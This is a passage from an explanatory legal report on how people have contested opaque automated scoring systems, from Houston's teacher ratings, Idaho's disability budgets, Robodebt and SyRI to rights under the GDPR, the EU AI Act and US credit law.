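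Houston's teachers faced the same kind of secrecy but had more success in court. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated them partly by their value-added scores from EVAAS. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of ineffective teachers, as defined by their scores. In each of three school years, between 20 and 25 percent of those teachers left.

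SAS, the company that owns EVAAS, kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district never checked the scores, and it admitted that a teacher could not recalculate her own. The teachers' expert could not do it either, although he had seen far more of the code than a teacher could. Even a proven mistake might have gone uncorrected. The district told teachers that changing one score meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everybody, which could alter all the other scores.

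The union and nine teachers sued. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas dismissed three of their four claims in his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). The most important of the three was that the scores were too biased and unstable to be rationally connected to good teaching. Smith held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" that produce only marginal results. He also found that the system was not unconstitutionally vague and did not deny teachers equal protection.

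The claim that survived concerned teachers' ability to check the calculation. A public school teacher facing dismissal has a right to learn the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory reported traces of cocaine in their urine. An appeals court had overturned the dismissals because the samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because a second laboratory can repeat a drug test but nobody outside SAS could repeat an EVAAS calculation.

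He did not find that any teacher's score was wrong. By "accuracy" he meant only that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. The teachers lost on construct validity but won on procedural regularity because they could not tell whether SAS had followed its own rule.

Houston's lawyers also argued, as Wisconsin's had, that the score was only one factor. Smith answered that it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would freely disregard a score that the district itself used to decide which teachers were ineffective.

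His ruling allowed the surviving claim to go to trial, but the district settled. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they cannot independently test, and to pay $237,000 in legal fees and expenses. The president of the local union said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

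### What disclosure revealed in Idaho

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities. About 3,600 people were in the programme when participants went to court. Each year an assessor records how much help a person needs with tasks such as eating, and software calculates a budget by starting from a fixed sum and adjusting it for each answer. For one woman's 2011 budget, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation.

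In 2011 Idaho cut many people's budgets, by as much as 40 percent according to the lawsuit (National Law Review, *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*). The state called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants (*K.W. v. Armstrong*). Federal judge B. Lynn Winmill stopped the cuts and made the state release documents it had used to calculate the budgets. His order restored about $30 million of assistance a year.

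The state started with 3,512 records to build its formula. About 1,300 were plainly wrong, and hundreds of others had identity numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems. One record listed a person's budget as $24 million. The state ultimately used only 733 records, which underrepresented one region. It knew that it should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so. The state itself estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little money.

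Before the state abolished human reviews, people could ask for one, and reviewers raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. This shows how much the reviews mattered, though the share of all budgets that were too low may have been smaller, because people with a good reason to complain were more likely to ask.

The remaining appeals were nearly useless. A participant had to show that she needed more money for her "health and safety", a term no rule defined, and the state did not say why it had turned her down. The hearing officer had no power to change a budget. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian to help them. Winmill quoted the state's programme manager, who testified that she was "not aware that we do anything" to make sure that people without help could appeal.

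Assessors scored each participant with a copyrighted test booklet, then copied the points by hand onto worksheets. A few points could change a participant's budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but could not copy it or use it as evidence at the hearing, so they could not prove a mistake in it.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), Winmill found that both the appeals and the formula violated due process. He went further than the Houston ruling by holding that the formula was so unreliable that it took people's benefits arbitrarily. He ordered the state to improve the formula and test it regularly, to define its standards, and to ensure that every participant had a suitable representative before it confirmed a cut. A few months later, the court's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) barred the state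 from using two exemptions in its public records law to withhold other budget information, but left access to the test booklet undecided.

The participants then waited years for a better system. The state promised a new formula in a settlement that the court approved in January 2017, and the court kept jurisdiction to enforce the settlement (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2025). According to an account the Idaho Legislature received (2026), the state planned to introduce the new model in June 2022, until the participants' lawyers raised new concerns that spring.

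Disclosure had also become an issue again, because the state wanted to keep the manual for its new assessment from participants, in line with the publisher's policy. *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (Lutz, 2023) reports that another judge, Candy Dale, told the state to give the manual to people who requested it in budget appeals or find a different assessment. The state asked the court to reconsider and lost, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work, but in November 2025 the ACLU of Idaho reported that the state still had no fair system in place.

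### Trade secrets in American courts

The Wisconsin justices protected Northpointe's trade secrets and let judges keep seeing the scores. Smith protected SAS's trade secrets too, but he put the burden on the school district. He wrote that if a public agency makes important employment decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy ..."

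The publisher of Idaho's test booklet feared that it would lose sales if people copied the booklet, and that people would prepare their answers. Winmill weighed those harms against the risk of wrongly cutting someone's benefits and decided that participants needed the material. As a compromise, he suggested releasing only the pages needed for an appeal, under a protective order limiting their use.

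Defendants have sometimes obtained the source code. Stewart describes the New Jersey case *State v. Pickett* as the first in which a court ordered disclosure of the source code for proprietary DNA analysis software.

Smith's approach is the most useful to people contesting a public agency's score, because they don't have to defeat the company's claim to secrecy. The agency must either find a score that people can check or stop using scores for that decision. The approach would not help the applicant whom the hypothetical lender refused, because constitutional due process does not bind a private lender.

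### Formulas without a proper legal basis

In Arkansas, nurses had used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid should get. In 2016 the state began using software that sorted people into groups and assigned each group a number of hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, sued along with others whose hours fell.

They argued that the state had adopted the new method without giving the public the notice that state law requires for a new rule. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts on that ground. In 2018, a trial judge permanently barred the state from using the method unless it adopted the method properly. Neither court had to decide whether the software measured people's needs well, and the state could still propose the same formula again with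 proper notice. Ten years earlier, Citron had warned that agencies were making rules through software without letting the public comment.

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a more serious legal defect. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but where the government lacked fortnightly figures, it divided the annual total evenly across the year.

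Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and lives on benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights of the year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed benefits. The government then demands money back, and she has to find old payslips to prove she owes nothing.

People could see what was wrong with this without the source code. It mattered more that the government's legal advice was secret. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought a public ruling, but the government did not appeal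 and kept sending demands based on averaging.

Robodebt collapsed after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had no valid basis for the debt. The royal commission later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, followed Amato's case. The judge who approved its settlement in 2021 said the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government cancelled the debts, refunded the money and paid a further A$112 million.

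### Fraud systems in Michigan and the Netherlands

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. The software looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it could create a difference by spreading a person's earnings evenly over weeks when she had not worked. It then sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account that she no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as an admission. The state demanded that people repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, and it collected the money by taking their tax refunds and wages.

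When the agency reviewed 22,427 cases that the MiDAS software had decided without human involvement, it found that 93 percent were not fraud. By then many people had paid. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants argued that the state had taken their property without proper notice or a hearing. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could sue for damages under the state constitution, and the state settled for $20 million. The courts had spent years on whether the claimants had sued in time and whether the constitution allowed damages, neither of which depended on how MiDAS worked.

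The Dutch system SyRI combined government records, including tax, benefit and housing data, to identify people who might be committing fraud. Cities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. The state did not tell people it had flagged them. It would not disclose the risk model even to the court, arguing that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection.

Civil society groups and a trade union challenged the Dutch law behind SyRI. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that the law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state needed to show that the intrusion was justified, but without access to the model the judges could not check whether SyRI worked as described or whether it discriminated. The groups did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. The state did not appeal, and it stopped using the system.

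### Why did the challengers win?

The seven disputes had quite different grounds and remedies.

| Dispute | Did the challengers have proof of error? | What mattered most to the result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | No | The judge said the score made no difference | The sentence stood, and reports now carry warnings |
| Houston | No | Teachers could not check their scores | The district stopped dismissing teachers over scores they cannot test |
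| Idaho | Yes, after disclosure | The formula was unreliable and appeals did not correct it | The state must replace the formula |
| Arkansas | They did not need it | The state had not adopted the formula properly | The courts stopped its use |
| Michigan | Yes, from the agency's review | The state took money without proper notice or a hearing | The state paid $20 million |
| SyRI | No | Nobody could check whether the intrusion was justified | The state stopped using the system |
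| Robodebt | Yes, in the method itself | The government had no legal basis for the debts | The government cancelled and refunded the debts |

People won the broadest relief when the system they challenged had no legal basis. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging could not establish a debt, nobody had to examine 433,000 people's payslips. But a government can often supply the missing legal basis. If Australia's parliament had authorised averaging from the start, the woman in the example would have received the same false debt and had a much weaker case.

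Houston and SyRI are the most encouraging cases for people facing an opaque score, because the challengers based their argument on the secrecy itself. But people can win on that argument without finding out whether their own scores were right. A Houston teacher with a low score could keep her job and never learn whether SAS had made a mistake. The argument also fails if the authority can persuade a court that the score did not matter, as in Wisconsin. That gives organisations a reason to describe every score as one factor among many, so a court needs evidence of how officials actually use scores. Smith had that evidence in Houston's written goals for removing teachers, while the Wisconsin justices had only the sentencing judge's account of how he decided a single case.

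Challenges that prove an error are the most likely to improve a formula, but challengers usually need disclosure before they can prove one. The Idaho challengers sued in January 2012, obtained documents through an injunction, and won their ruling on the formula in 2016. Nobody outside the state government could have known from a budget notice that the state had discarded most of its data.

### A survey of 168 disputes

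Stewart looked for patterns in a much larger group of disputes, from 2012 to 2025. His survey begins with five ways a challenge can fail. The examples here come mostly from the disputes above.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Opacity: the person does not know the reason | Idaho's notices did not explain why a budget had fallen |
| Explanation without evidence: she cannot verify the reason | A Houston teacher could read her score but not recalculate it |
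| Evidence without a forum: she has nowhere to take her evidence | A website removes a post and offers no appeal |
| Forum without standards: nobody has said what she must prove | Idaho did not define "health and safety" |
| Standards without remedies: she wins but nothing is corrected | Robodebt continued after the tribunal's rulings |

The list is useful because it shows that an explanation solves only the first problem. Stewart also assigns each dispute one main type, which is harder to do convincingly when a dispute involves several problems. Idaho's participants were not given reasons, could not use the test booklet as evidence, had no defined standard to meet, and appealed to officers who could not change a budget.

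The survey's main finding is that challengers rarely succeeded without access to evidence, such as a system's inputs, outputs or logic. Among the 120 disputes that had ended, challengers succeeded in 1 of the 11 where they had no access and 101 of the 109 where they had at least some. But they lost all six cases against online platforms that Stewart counts as having full access. He attributes those losses to Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

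Stewart does not claim that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, judges may order disclosure more readily in strong cases, and organisations with something to hide may settle once they have to disclose it. Another 48 disputes were unresolved, including 17 of the 28 without access. Stewart also coded every case alone and rechecked 50 of them two weeks later. His two sets of codes mostly matched, but this check cannot reveal a mistake that he made both times.

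The coding rules probably produce part of the pattern. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims remained general. Specific claims are more likely to succeed regardless of how much access the challengers had.

Many of the successes also did not involve a person challenging a score that affected them. They include Amazon's decision to abandon its own hiring tool, a government case about Grubhub's hidden fees, and the New York comptroller's audit of Local Law 144, which appears in two categories. Some of the losses had little to do with evidence. Courts sent three disputes brought by Uber and Lyft drivers to private arbitration, and a federal agency took no action on two complaints.

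Stewart's counts also differ slightly, with 13 lost cases without access in his list but 10 in his main table. The difference may come from the Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn cases, which he lists as having no access but discusses as failures despite access. Using 13 would lower the success rate without access from 9 to 7 percent, so this discrepancy matters less than the descriptions of individual cases.

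Several of those descriptions do not match the judgments. Stewart writes that the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that the opacity of COMPAS was "a significant problem", but the phrase comes from Abrahamson's separate opinion and describes the court's own lack of understanding. Stewart also lists *People v. Wakefield* as a case in which New York's highest court required disclosure of DNA software, but that court upheld the conviction in 2022 even though the defence had not received the source code.

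The platform cases are also weak evidence about access. *Twitter v. Taamneh* and *Gonzalez v. Google* reached the U.S. Supreme Court on motions to dismiss, before the plaintiffs could obtain internal evidence about the algorithms. The court decided *Taamneh* under an anti-terrorism law and declined to rule on Section 230 in *Gonzalez*.

The most important problem is that Stewart's list misses people who won because they had no access. It records full access for SyRI, although the state kept the risk model from the court, and it omits the Houston case. If we count both as successes without access, the success rate for people without access rises from 1 in 11 to 3 in 13. That is still far below the rate for people with access, but the two cases show that a court can treat missing evidence as a reason to rule against the organisation that withheld it.

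Access to evidence also depended on who was suing. In the resolved disputes, government agencies always had at least some evidence, while 9 of the 32 challengers with the fewest resources had none. Agencies can often demand records before they bring a case. A person with a refusal letter usually has to find a lawyer and sue before getting the records, but a lawyer may not take the case without them.

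## What rights does European law give?

European data protection law lets people demand some of those records without suing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, binds private lenders as well as public bodies, so it covers cases that American due process does not. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them and how it uses that data. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone.

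A request under Article 15 is normally free, and the organisation usually has a month to answer. The applicant with the paid-off car loan could find the wrong debt figure this way, and Article 16 would oblige the credit bureau to correct it. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The duty to provide this information is clear only for decisions that fall under Article 22, so the parties often argue first about whether software made the decision.

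### When software decides alone

Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met (Verfassungsblog, 2023): there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or significantly affect the person. The GDPR's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

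A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by an Austrian ministry, explain that the person must have both the training and the authority to depart from the computer's proposal. A loan officer whose rules forbid him to approve anyone with a score of 580 or less has no such authority. But many lawyers thought that Article 22 no longer applied once a person actually reviewed each case, even if that person nearly always deferred to the computer.

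An organisation may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

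This is close to a right of contestability, but Article 22 sets no standard for the review. An officer who sees that the score of 450 is below 480 and confirms the refusal has arguably intervened. The GDPR also doesn't cover criminal sentencing, because a separate directive governs the use of data in criminal justice. A European defendant in Eric Loomis's position would have to rely on that directive and on the right to a fair trial.

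### Did the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

In 2016, before the GDPR applied, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed. They pointed out that only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of a decision already reached, and recitals help to interpret a law but are not binding. Article 22 does not include explanation among the safeguards it lists.

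Some scholars read Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR as a right to learn how a system works in general, partly because it refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests information about the future. On this reading, a lender could tell every applicant that it considers debt and credit history, and would not have to explain why it refused a particular application.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is "meaningful" only if a person can use it to exercise her rights, including the right to contest. Their opponents' argument about Article 22 is more convincing, because the omission there is hard to dismiss. But a general description is of very little use to someone who has to contest a particular refusal, which favours Selbst and Powles's reading of Article 15.

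National authorities had to decide such cases without an agreed answer. According to *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses from the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, Austria's data protection authority required organisations to disclose the inputs, their weights and the person's resulting classification. The country's Federal Administrative Court asked for the underlying principle of the calculation, but not the formula.

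### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first considered who makes the decision when one company computes a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a poor score to a person known in the case as OQ, and a lender then refused OQ credit. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and erase some of the data, as Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts. SCHUFA described its method in outline but treated the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

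If SCHUFA was right, people like OQ had almost no way to learn how their scores were calculated. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender, which would have to explain it, didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

A German court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It reported that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost every case. The CJEU ruled in *Case C-634/21* (2023) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

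SCHUFA's position had some merit, because a credit bureau does not grant or refuse loans and may not know how much each lender relies on its scores. The best argument for the ruling is that, without it, two companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing one decision between them.

The ruling also makes the applicant's rights against the bureau depend on how the lender uses the score, which she cannot observe. A lender can say that the score was one factor among several, much as Wisconsin and Houston did. Human intervention is also harder to arrange, because the lender decides on the loan but only the bureau can correct the score.

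Credit scoring remained possible under the exceptions in Article 22. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed fully automated scoring.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The second case concerned what the company has to explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, and an Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The company had neither given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor properly explained why it could not.

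That victory didn't get her the information, so she had to bring further proceedings to enforce the decision. The company had given her information suggesting that her credit was good, so the refusal of such a small contract was hard to understand. The court in Vienna therefore asked the CJEU what an explanation must contain and how anyone could verify it, as the opening summary of *Case C-203/22* (2025) indicates.

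The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that a company might give a counterfactual explanation, stating how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

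Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a company that claims this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule denying access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret. Austria had such a rule, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that it was contrary to EU law.

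This largely settles the dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. A person has a right to an explanation of the decision about her under Article 15, so it doesn't matter that the recital is not binding. The rule on secrets also improves on the position in Wisconsin, where neither the judges nor the defendant knew the weights in COMPAS. In Europe an authority or court should at least see them, though that helps only if it has the expertise to check them.

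It is less clear how the ruling applies to complex models, where methods such as LIME and SHAP can give conflicting explanations of the same refusal. The CJEU endorsed neither method, and a lender that sends an applicant one of these explanations may not have explained the principles it "actually applied".

### An answer for the invented score

Antunes (2025), writing in *World IP Review*, says a compliant explanation should identify the data used, the main criteria and their relative influence, the connection to the result, and the consequences. The lender could write the following to the applicant who scored 450.

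| What the lender explains | Possible wording | What the applicant can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | "We used your four years of credit history and your debt, which is 45 percent of your income and includes a car loan." | Whether the facts are right |
| Criteria | "Everyone starts with 500 points. Your history added 40 and your debt took away 90." | Whether the points add up |
| Result | "You scored 450, and we approve at 480. You would have passed with debt of 30 percent." | Whether a correction would change the decision |
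| Consequences | "We refused the loan on this score alone. You may send us your comments and ask a credit officer to decide again." | What she can do next |

The last row goes beyond Article 15 because it includes a reminder of her rights under Article 22. The whole answer is far more useful to her than the formula S = 500 + 10h − 2d, even though the formula is complete and exact.

Antunes thinks a qualitative indication of each criterion's influence is enough. A lender could then write that debt counted strongly against her and history slightly in her favour. With that and the figures on file, she could still discover the wrong car loan, but not the weight mistyped as 3 instead of 2. To discover that mistake, she would need the points in the letter and the announced rule, so a lender that wants people to be able to check its work should disclose both.

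Even the fuller answer does little to help her dispute the cut-off or the score's construct validity, although it can reveal an input that the law forbids.

The answer is also harder to write when a credit bureau produces the score. If the lender does not share its cut-off with the bureau, the bureau cannot tell the applicant what would have changed the result, and she would have to ask both companies.

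### Decisions with a person involved

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows a person to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects or significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

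The right covers most of the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems. These include assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants, grading students and determining whether people qualify for public benefits. The European Parliament added the article late in the negotiations. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position had contained it.

| | GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act Article 86 |
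|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | The organisation responsible for the data | The organisation that uses the AI system |
| Role of the software | It decides alone, or others draw strongly on its score | The decision rests on its output, even if a person takes it |
| Systems | Any software that processes personal data | High-risk AI systems only |
| What a person can demand | Her data, an explanation and usually a human review | An explanation |
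| Highest fine | €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None set specifically for this article |

The main advance is in the second row. Wendehorst and Dorffner acknowledge that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right, but they think Article 86 still goes somewhat further, covering any use of a system that by its nature can substantially influence the outcome. A recital suggests a narrower reading because it refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output.

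The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center argues that the explanation must also cover whether a person could have corrected the output and whether anyone did. This would help someone who is told that her score was only one factor, because the organisation would have to commit to an account of how much the score mattered. No court had confirmed this interpretation when the manual appeared.

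Article 86 is also narrower than the GDPR in that it covers only AI. The Act's recitals exclude systems that merely carry out rules written by people. Article 86 therefore probably does not cover software like that behind Universal Credit or Robodebt, or the invented formula if the lender's staff had chosen the weights. If a computer had learned the same weights from past loans, the lender would have a much weaker case that the formula was excluded.

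The provider of a system on the list can also argue that the system performs only a minor task and is therefore not high-risk. This exception does not cover systems that profile people. Wendehorst and Dorffner would not let an organisation using a high-risk system excuse itself by claiming that it used the system only for a minor task.

Article 86 gives a person the right to have a decision explained, but not to have it reconsidered. A person can complain to the authority that supervises AI products, but Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt whether such a complaint counts as a remedy. Overturning the decision would require another law, such as the GDPR or a ban on discrimination.

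### Did the Digital Omnibus postpone Article 86?

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Summaries tend to describe the change broadly. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, for example, says in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and readers could easily take that to include Article 86.

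Article 86 applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus left unchanged, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. The amended Article 113 does not postpone it, because the new date for stand-alone systems covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment sets no separate date for it.

However, the amended Article 111(2) may mean that hardly anyone can use the right before December 2027. For high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the date Chapter III applies, the Act covers operators only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date. If the date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, every system now in use falls into this group. A lender that started using its software in 2025 could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until it substantially redesigns the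 software, which it may never do. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not their systems are redesigned.

The article's wording favours the lender, because it refers to "operators", a term that includes organisations that use AI systems as well as those that sell them. But a court might still decide that the grace period was not meant to delay explanations. The recital on the grace period is about giving providers time and sparing them new certification, and a lender can explain a refusal without redesigning anything.

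The postponement of two provisions also makes Article 86 harder to use. One, in Section 1 of Chapter III, classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could also argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already includes credit scoring. The other, in Section 3, requires that people be told when a high-risk system helped decide their case. Until it applies, many people will not know there is anything to ask about. For now, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR, whose rights the AI Omnibus did not postpone.

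### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 itself in a separate bill. The dispute was mainly about the word "necessary" in the exception for contracts. On a strict reading, automation is not necessary if a person could make the same decision. An officer could work out the invented score by hand in a minute, so the lender could not rely on the exception. Under the Commission's wording, the exception could apply even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal also rephrased the article to state when organisations may use automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them.

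Supporters could fairly say that under the strict reading the exception would almost never apply, since a person can in principle make nearly any decision about a contract. The strict reading might also lead lenders to employ people to repeat the computer's arithmetic, which would raise the cost of small loans without helping anyone. The rights to human intervention and to contest the result would remain.

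Opponents could answer that the necessity requirement forces an organisation to justify automation before using it, while a review afterwards protects only people who ask for one. The Research Institute's manual also cites studies showing that organisations often ignore requests for information or fail to answer them lawfully, which is a reason to doubt that reviews would work much better.

The opponents have the stronger case while reviews are this unreliable. An applicant loses little when software calculates her score if an officer who can overrule it will look at her bank statements. If no such officer does, the restriction on automated decisions is one of the few things she can use against the lender.

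Member state governments dropped the change from the Council's compromise texts in early 2026. The AI Omnibus that became law in July does not amend the GDPR, so it left Article 22 unchanged. Both the Council and the European Parliament would have to agree to any change to the article.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone without showing that this is necessary for a contract, authorised by a specific law or based on explicit consent. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

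People still have the right to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An applicant in Leeds can therefore demand much the same review as one in Vienna, but she has weaker grounds for objecting to software deciding her case at all.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and organisations have to consider how far profiling produced the result. This should prevent a lender from relying on an officer who signs whatever the computer proposes. It is less clear whether a credit bureau's score can still count as the decision. *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, predicted that British courts would follow the SCHUFA ruling, but it covers the old article, and EU judgments made after Brexit do not bind those courts.

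## What rights does American law give?

The United States has no general law like the GDPR. An American's rights depend on who uses the score and for what purpose. A welfare recipient can rely on the Constitution, and a loan applicant can rely on two federal statutes from the 1970s. A job applicant usually has no right to hear why an employer turned her down. In January 2027, Colorado and California will add rights that cover several of these fields.

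### Due process for a benefits score

The Constitution bars the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. A benefit counts as property once the law entitles someone to it, so a state that cuts it must give the recipient notice and a chance to object. The Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection.

How good that chance must be depends on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1976. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports, and he could get a full hearing only afterwards. The court weighed three factors:

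1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much other safeguards would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The court ruled against Eldridge because it considered medical reports reliable and because disability benefits do not depend on financial need. Six years earlier, it had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, which people need to live on.

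Suppose a state's software scores how much help disabled people need at home and cuts 5,000 people's hours of care. A mistyped weight makes 500 of the cuts wrong. The private interest is strong, since someone who loses ten hours of care a week may have nobody to help them out of bed. Sending all 5,000 people their answers, their points and the official rule might cost $50,000. If 300 of them then proved the mistake in their own cases, the state would have paid about $167 per correction.

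Citron feared that courts would reject expert testimony as too expensive under this test. An expert for one hearing might cost $5,000, which is a lot to spend on one person's claim. But if the expert finds the mistyped weight, the state can correct all 500 cuts, and the fee works out to $10 per cut. The *Mathews* opinion supports spreading the cost this way, because it tells courts to judge a procedure by the risk of error in the general run of cases rather than in rare exceptions.

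The risk of error is hard to measure. In Eldridge's case, competing figures for the agency's reversal rate ranged from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of those appealed to a late stage. Using the low figure as an error rate assumes that every unappealed decision was correct, while the high figure covers only people who had a reason to persist. Idaho's budget reviews left the same uncertainty.

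### What a refused borrower receives

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 lets people see and dispute the records behind it. For the applicant who scored 450, the two work like this:

1. Within 30 days of receiving her completed application, the lender tells her that it has refused the loan.
2. It gives her the specific main reasons, or tells her that she has 60 days to ask for them. Regulation B, which spells out the lender's duties, does not accept "you did not reach our qualifying score" as a reason.
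3. Because it used a credit report, the lender names the bureau that supplied it. It tells her that she can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any mistakes. If it relied on a credit score, it also discloses the number, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered hers.
4. She requests the report and finds the car loan that she has paid off.
5. She disputes the entry. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify.

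With the correct debt figure, she would score 484 and pass. But neither Act requires the lender to reopen her application, so she has to apply again.

The lender might give "debt too high compared with income" and "credit history too short" as its reasons. This is more than it has to disclose, because the official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. Neither Act entitles the applicant to the weights or the cut-off.

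| Her objection | What she receives that helps | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The debt figure is wrong | The bureau's record of her loans | The income figure the lender used, if she did not supply it |
| The software misapplied the rule | Her score | The announced rule and a record of the calculation |
| The score does not measure creditworthiness | The main factors | The outcome the developer predicted, and how well the score predicted it |
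| The cut-off is too high | Her score and the possible range | The cut-off and other borrowers' repayment records |
| The lender used a forbidden input | The main reasons | The full list of inputs and the results for other applicants |

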